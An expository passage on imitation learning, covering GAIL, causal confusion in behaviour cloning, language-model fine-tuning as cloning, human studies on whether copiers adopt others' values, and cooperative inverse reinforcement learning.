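IRL methods deal with compounding errors by letting the learner practise. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) studied a learner that infers a reward and then finds the best policy for it. They proved that if the learner can consider any reward function and has complete data, its policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator's does, with later steps discounted. This extends Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals by treating every combination of state and action as a separate feature.

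If matching the frequencies is the goal, the learner can pursue it without first working out a reward. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, does this with a second neural network called a discriminator:

1. Let the learner act, and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish the learner's steps from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a step came from the learner.
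3. Give the learner a reward of −ln D(s, a) for each step, and use reinforcement learning to improve its policy slightly.
4. Repeat from step 1.

A step that looks like the demonstrator's (D = 0.1) gets a reward of 2.30, while one that looks like the learner's (D = 0.9) gets 0.11. A learner that drifts onto the verge gets little reward while it stays there, so it has an incentive to return even if no one has shown it how.

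If training succeeds completely, the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and D is 0.5 everywhere. Every step then earns a reward of 0.69, whatever the learner does, so the final discriminator cannot be used to infer what the demonstrator wanted. The method's useful product is the policy.

Ho and Ermon compared cloning with GAIL on simulated control tasks, using the same demonstrations and the same policy network design for both. Higher scores are better, including the negative ones for Reacher.

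| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage was greatest when demonstrations were scarce. Each demonstration contained only about 50 steps, so four provided about 200 examples for cloning. On Hopper, most of the difference disappeared with 25 demonstrations. Cloning did better on Reacher, where adjusting GAIL raised its score with four demonstrations to −32.4, still well below cloning's score.

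However, GAIL needed 25 million steps of practice in the environment for Hopper and 75 million for Humanoid, while cloning needed none. Ho and Ermon report that training the demonstrators from the true reward took a comparable amount of practice. The exact scores for the larger tasks call for some caution, because Ho and Ermon did not average them over several trained policies as they did for Reacher. On Walker, one of the larger tasks, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25.

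Later methods, such as those of Swamy and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, need less practice. Ho and Ermon had already suggested using cloning to give GAIL a better starting policy.

### Copying the wrong cue

A machine trained by copying can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately and still misidentify what causes them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may fail to brake when it should.

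Suppose the driver stops once in every 200 frames of video and brakes for 10 of them. A policy that repeats the previous frame's action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is right on 99 per cent of frames. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action. It starts without braking, so it never brakes, and it fails on every drive that includes a stop.

De Haan and colleagues tested the problem on five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to what the learner could see. In the video game Pong, for example, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when they played.

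They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A cloner given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it, but drove about half as far (145 compared with 269). It also needed more interventions on average (2.9 compared with 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although the number of collisions varied widely.

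To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any combination of its inputs switched off. They then test different combinations either by letting the network act and measuring its total reward, or by asking the demonstrator about states where different combinations lead to different actions. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so they estimate each input's contribution separately instead of testing every combination.

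On two of the tasks, when the network could act and receive a score, it took tens of runs to approach the performance of learners that did not have the misleading cue. GAIL did equally well on one of these tasks, Hopper, but took about 1,500 runs. It did no better than chance on the Atari games. Asking the demonstrator was less effective overall and did not work on the Atari games.

The more successful remedy therefore gave the learner feedback that cloning leaves out, and a single total reward at the end of each run was enough. De Haan and colleagues point out that this can be more practical than asking a human driver what to do, since no one can safely put the driver in every dangerous situation a learner might reach.

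Researchers have since looked for remedies that need less feedback. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, a common source of confusion, and uses only recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state to help identify which inputs to hide from the learner. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the learner's attention, and improves an earlier remedy when combined with it.

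Learners that infer a reward can also have this problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred rewards from people's comparisons of different runs. The learners confused causes with correlates even with many comparisons.

### Training language models on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in training language models, is behaviour cloning applied to text. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the example answers. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) explains that the model learns to predict each token of an example answer from the prompt and the tokens before it.

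When the model writes its own answer, it has to continue from its own text, so an early slip in a calculation can leave it with a line of reasoning unlike any in the examples. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this fragility as a reason to infer a reward instead.

Foster and colleagues' results suggest that longer answers do not have to make the problem worse. Language models use the same parameters for every token, which meets one of the conditions. Human writers do not always continue a text the same way, so the strongest guarantee does not apply. But if an answer receives a single score between 0 and 1, there is a weaker guarantee that still does not depend on the answer's length. Under it, halving the shortfall may take four times as many examples instead of twice as many. It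 also assumes that the model can reproduce the writer's policy.

IRL is in one respect easier to apply to text than to robots, because the transition model is trivial. The next state is the existing text plus the new token. Methods in which the model practises must still generate and score many answers, which takes computation that fine-tuning on existing answers avoids.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early attempt to train language models this way. Alignment from Demonstration, another 2024 approach, learns a reward from example answers. Reward models more often learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that these comparisons can be noisy, be expensive to collect and raise privacy concerns.

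Two methods from 2025 apply the idea to reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues use worked solutions to infer a reward for the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. *Escaping the Verifier* needs only questions and expert answers. One model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a second model, the critic, learns to distinguish the first model's answers from the expert's. Both models train by reinforcement learning, in a contest similar to GAIL's. The critic replaces a program that checks answers, which is useful when no such program exists, but it has to be trained alongside the first model.

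Copying and inferring a reward are not clearly separate in this setting. *Beyond Imitation* argues that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for each token implicitly. The reasoning is related to the softmax rule, under which differences in log probability reflect differences in value. For example, if fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, a reward based on the change in log probability would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The paper uses a reward of this kind, measured against a baseline, to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

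A reward inferred from demonstrations can help a model recover from its own mistakes, but it helps less when the demonstrator is wrong. Suppose the example solutions repeatedly make the same arithmetic error. A cloned model learns the error, and a critic trained on the same solutions rewards the model for making it. A program that checks the final answers would give those solutions no reward, just as the lack of reward from option A corrected the value shaper.

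## Does a copier come to share the demonstrator's values?

A cloned policy can reproduce what a person does without representing what the person wants, and the same may be true of people who copy. Someone who has watched a friend may act as the friend does, want what the friend wants, or know what the friend wants, and each of these can happen without the others.

### Acting, wanting and knowing

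Suppose a drinks machine has a left button that gives tea and a right button that gives coffee. A demonstrator presses the right button three times while several learners watch. The learners know which button gives which drink, and at first they do not care about either drink.

A learner that uses decision biasing leans towards the right button on its next turn, but its values do not change.

A value shaper with an imitation rate of 0.2 raises its value for pressing the right button to 0.49. At an inverse temperature of 3, it then presses that button 81 per cent of the time.

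Another learner might come to want coffee, with a reward function that gives 0.49 to coffee and 0 to tea. Like the value shaper, it presses the right button 81 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

A learner that uses IRL infers that the demonstrator wants coffee, but this doesn't change the learner's own reward function. The learner can adopt her reward as its own, use the inference to bring her coffee, or ignore it.

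Now an engineer swaps the two drinks and tells everyone. The value shaper still presses the right button 81 per cent of the time and gets tea. The learner that wants coffee plans with the new layout and presses the left button 81 per cent of the time. The value shaper stored a number for pressing a button that is not connected to what the button delivers, so its preference also would not lead it to make coffee with a kettle.

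The value shaper's preference also wears off, because neither drink gives it any reward. The learner that wants coffee receives a reward of 0.49 from every cup, so its preference lasts.

Najar and colleagues accept that value shaping leaves the learner's reward function unchanged, but they also write that people who learn this way adopt others' preferences as their own. This is true of preferences between the symbols in their experiments. However, participants' only reason to choose a symbol was that it could win points, so they did not need a new aim to adopt those preferences.

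A value shaper can even take on a preference without knowing where it came from. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, which covers six studies with 1,550 people, describes an observer who watches a demonstrator choose whom to interact with. The observer may mistake the demonstrator's personal preference for a fact about the people chosen, and so become prejudiced against a group that is no different from any other. Because the observer believes the difference is real, they have little reason to correct the prejudice.

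### How a stored value could become an aim

In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) reviews research on how people and animals acquire new aims, and argues that a stored value can become part of the reward function. The main evidence is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. Afterwards, the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. If they had wanted the cue just as a sign of sugar water, they should have stopped.

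One objection is that stored values are by definition separate from rewards. Rigoli replies that anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned must accept that values can enter it from outside.

Value shaping might produce a shared aim through the same process, if watching someone made the learner value the coffee more as well as the button. But the rats had no demonstrator, so their behaviour does not show that this happens in social learning.

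### Taking over someone else's aim

Rigoli proposes a more direct route, called imitative incentive learning. The learner infers what the demonstrator wants, as in IRL, and then comes to want it too, so its own reward function changes. Unlike the rats, the learner does not need to experience the new outcome together with something it already wants.

To show that copiers come to share the demonstrator's values, an experiment has to show that they want something they did not care about before, and that they want it for itself. Rigoli explains why several well-known findings do not show this. In Najar's experiments, people may have learned from the demonstrator's choices which symbol was more likely to bring a reward. In a study of "goal contagion", people who read about someone trying to earn money pursued money more, but only if they already cared about it.

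In another study, participants chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones on behalf of a partner. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. But they had received feedback about the partner's preferences after every choice, which may have worked as approval or disapproval.

The best evidence, according to Rigoli, comes from a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged 3 to 5. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. They then saw other children receive discs while doing a task, though they could not see what those children were doing. After that, the discs did improve their performance.

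The children had never received anything in exchange for a disc, so Rigoli concludes that they wanted the discs for themselves. But they could have guessed that the discs were good for something, since adults were handing them out to other children. It would help to run a test like the one with the rats, in which researchers show the children that discs can't be exchanged for anything and don't impress anyone, then see whether the children still work to get them. A related article, *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describes the result more cautiously, as consistent with the idea that the children inferred and then adopted their peers' aim.

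Rigoli's review also leaves open whether people adopt aims more readily from those who resemble them, and whether an adopted aim fades when they stop seeing others pursue it.

### Is agreement its own reward?

People might also copy because agreeing with others is rewarding. A person who presses the coffee button for this reason wants to agree with others and may not want coffee. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested this explanation in two online studies with 359 people playing in groups of three.

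In each round, all three players chose between the same two abstract shapes, then saw each other's choices and what each shape paid. Both shapes paid the same on average, but in each round the program cut the lower payoff to zero, so each player either won money or got nothing. The program also gave both shapes a background colour that depended on whether the player had won and how many others had made the same choice. If agreement is a reward as money is, people should come to like the colours that appear with agreement.

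People conformed. When a shape had just paid nothing, they were more likely to choose it again if both other players had also chosen it than if both had chosen differently. But they did not come to prefer the colours that went with agreement, either when they chose between new shapes in those colours or when they rated how pleasant the colours were. In the first study, their ratings did change with winning and losing. A model in which money is the only reward and people have a separate tendency to copy also fitted their choices better than one in which agreement is an extra reward.

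The colour test was not very sensitive, because even money had only a small effect on it. In the second study, people preferred winning colours to losing ones only when the other players had disagreed with them. Half the participants in that study played for charity, and their ratings did not consistently follow either money or agreement. The test could therefore have missed a weak reward from agreement. Mauter and Liljeholm did not preregister the studies. They acknowledge that agreement may matter more when people meet in person or fear exclusion.

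In the best-fitting model, copying changes the stored value of a shape, so what Mauter and Liljeholm call imitation is closer to value shaping than to decision biasing. The result is therefore not evidence against value shaping. The experiment also could not show people adopting a new aim, because all the players were trying to win money from the start.

### Moral choices

Moral choices are a better test of whether values spread, because people differ in what they care about. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman (2025) asked whether people change how they approach moral dilemmas after learning how others judge those dilemmas. Decision biasing did not adequately explain the data, and value shaping better explained why the changes lasted. The work has appeared as a conference abstract, which does not give the number of participants, the dilemmas or the effect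 size.

Even a lasting change of this kind can leave a person's aims unchanged. Someone who wants to prevent harm might learn from others that following a simple rule prevents more harm than judging each case separately. They would then value the rule more, but their aim would still be to prevent harm.

In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) tested whether social learning changes what people care about. They scanned the brains of 32 people who reported die rolls and could earn €2 to €8 more by lying. Participants also predicted whether members of a group had lied, and learned the answer each time. The group's behaviour was in fact simulated, mostly honest in one part of the experiment and mostly dishonest in another.

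The researchers compared two explanations. In simplified form, the value of lying to a participant is

value of lying = m × extra money − h + c × P(others lie)

where m is how much the person cares about money, h is the moral cost of lying, and c is the tendency to conform. Suppose m is 0.5, h is 2.5 and the lie earns €4. Without social influence, lying is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If c is 1 and the person thinks others lie 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.3. Benistant and colleagues call this a valuation bias. A preference shift would instead change m or h. If h fell to 1.7, lying would again be worth 0.3, but the person would now care less about honesty, whatever others did.

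Participants lied in 55.3 per cent of rounds before they learned about either group, 69.6 per cent with the dishonest group and 60 per cent with the honest one. The difference between the honest group and the initial rounds was not statistically significant. The model that best explained their choices included a valuation bias that changed as they learned about the group, and Benistant and colleagues conclude that people's established preferences stayed the same. Consistent with this, the order in which participants met the groups made no detectable difference to how often they lied, although a study this small could easily miss such an effect.

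The two moral studies are compatible. A valuation bias depends on what a person believes about others, and such a belief can last after the others are gone. A lasting change in behaviour therefore does not show that someone's own values have changed.

Other research on lasting influence has the same limitation. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, people who had seen peers favour healthy food rated unhealthy foods 3.95 on average three days later, compared with 4.81 among people who had seen peers favour unhealthy food. The two groups may have come to like different foods, or may have remembered which ratings were normal. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* found that 90 minutes of training with a partner could shift people's perceptual judgements for up to six weeks, but those judgements did not involve wanting anything.

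### Fetching coffee without wanting it

Sometimes a learner should not share the demonstrator's values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could use IRL to learn that people want coffee in the morning, but the robot should not want coffee itself. If it adopted its owner's reward function and only one cup was left, it might take the cup for itself.

In cooperative IRL, the game described earlier, the person and the robot share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the person's preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. Its one fixed aim is to maximize the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. When it learns that the person wants coffee, it assigns a value to her having coffee.

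This makes the inference demanding, because the robot has to work out whose cup matters as well as what should be in it. Unlike a value shaper, it gets no correction from rewards of its own, so any error in the inferred reward affects how it treats the person.

The robot also has to allow for the possibility that the person is teaching it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that ordinary IRL assumes the robot watches passively and the person acts as if it were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person may do better by taking the robot into account. In their example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

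Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02. A robot that assumes she is maximizing her own immediate reward will conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore earns her 0.02 less from her own work but 4.1 more from the robot's.

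Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from those that simply earned the most reward. A demonstrator seeking only reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, while one trying to inform the robot also visited other good places. For the teaching to work perfectly, though, the person and the robot would have to agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

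Knowing what someone wants also doesn't give a learner a reason to provide it. A shopkeeper who learns that a customer badly wants coffee can serve it quickly or raise the price. In cooperative IRL, the robot has a reason to help because the game defines the robot's reward as equal to the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where employees have their own desires and employers have to offer incentives. They argue that a robot has no such desires, so the only obstacle is that its designers cannot write down the right reward. That argument works only if the designers can give the robot the aim of serving people.

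A learner that shares the demonstrator's aim already has a reason to act on it. A flatmate who has come to want a clean kitchen will clean it even when nobody else is home. Rigoli speculates that people evolved to take on each other's aims because this helps them cooperate. Sharing an aim works well when everyone can enjoy the result, as with a clean kitchen, but it makes people rivals when only one of them can have what they both want, such as the last cup of coffee.
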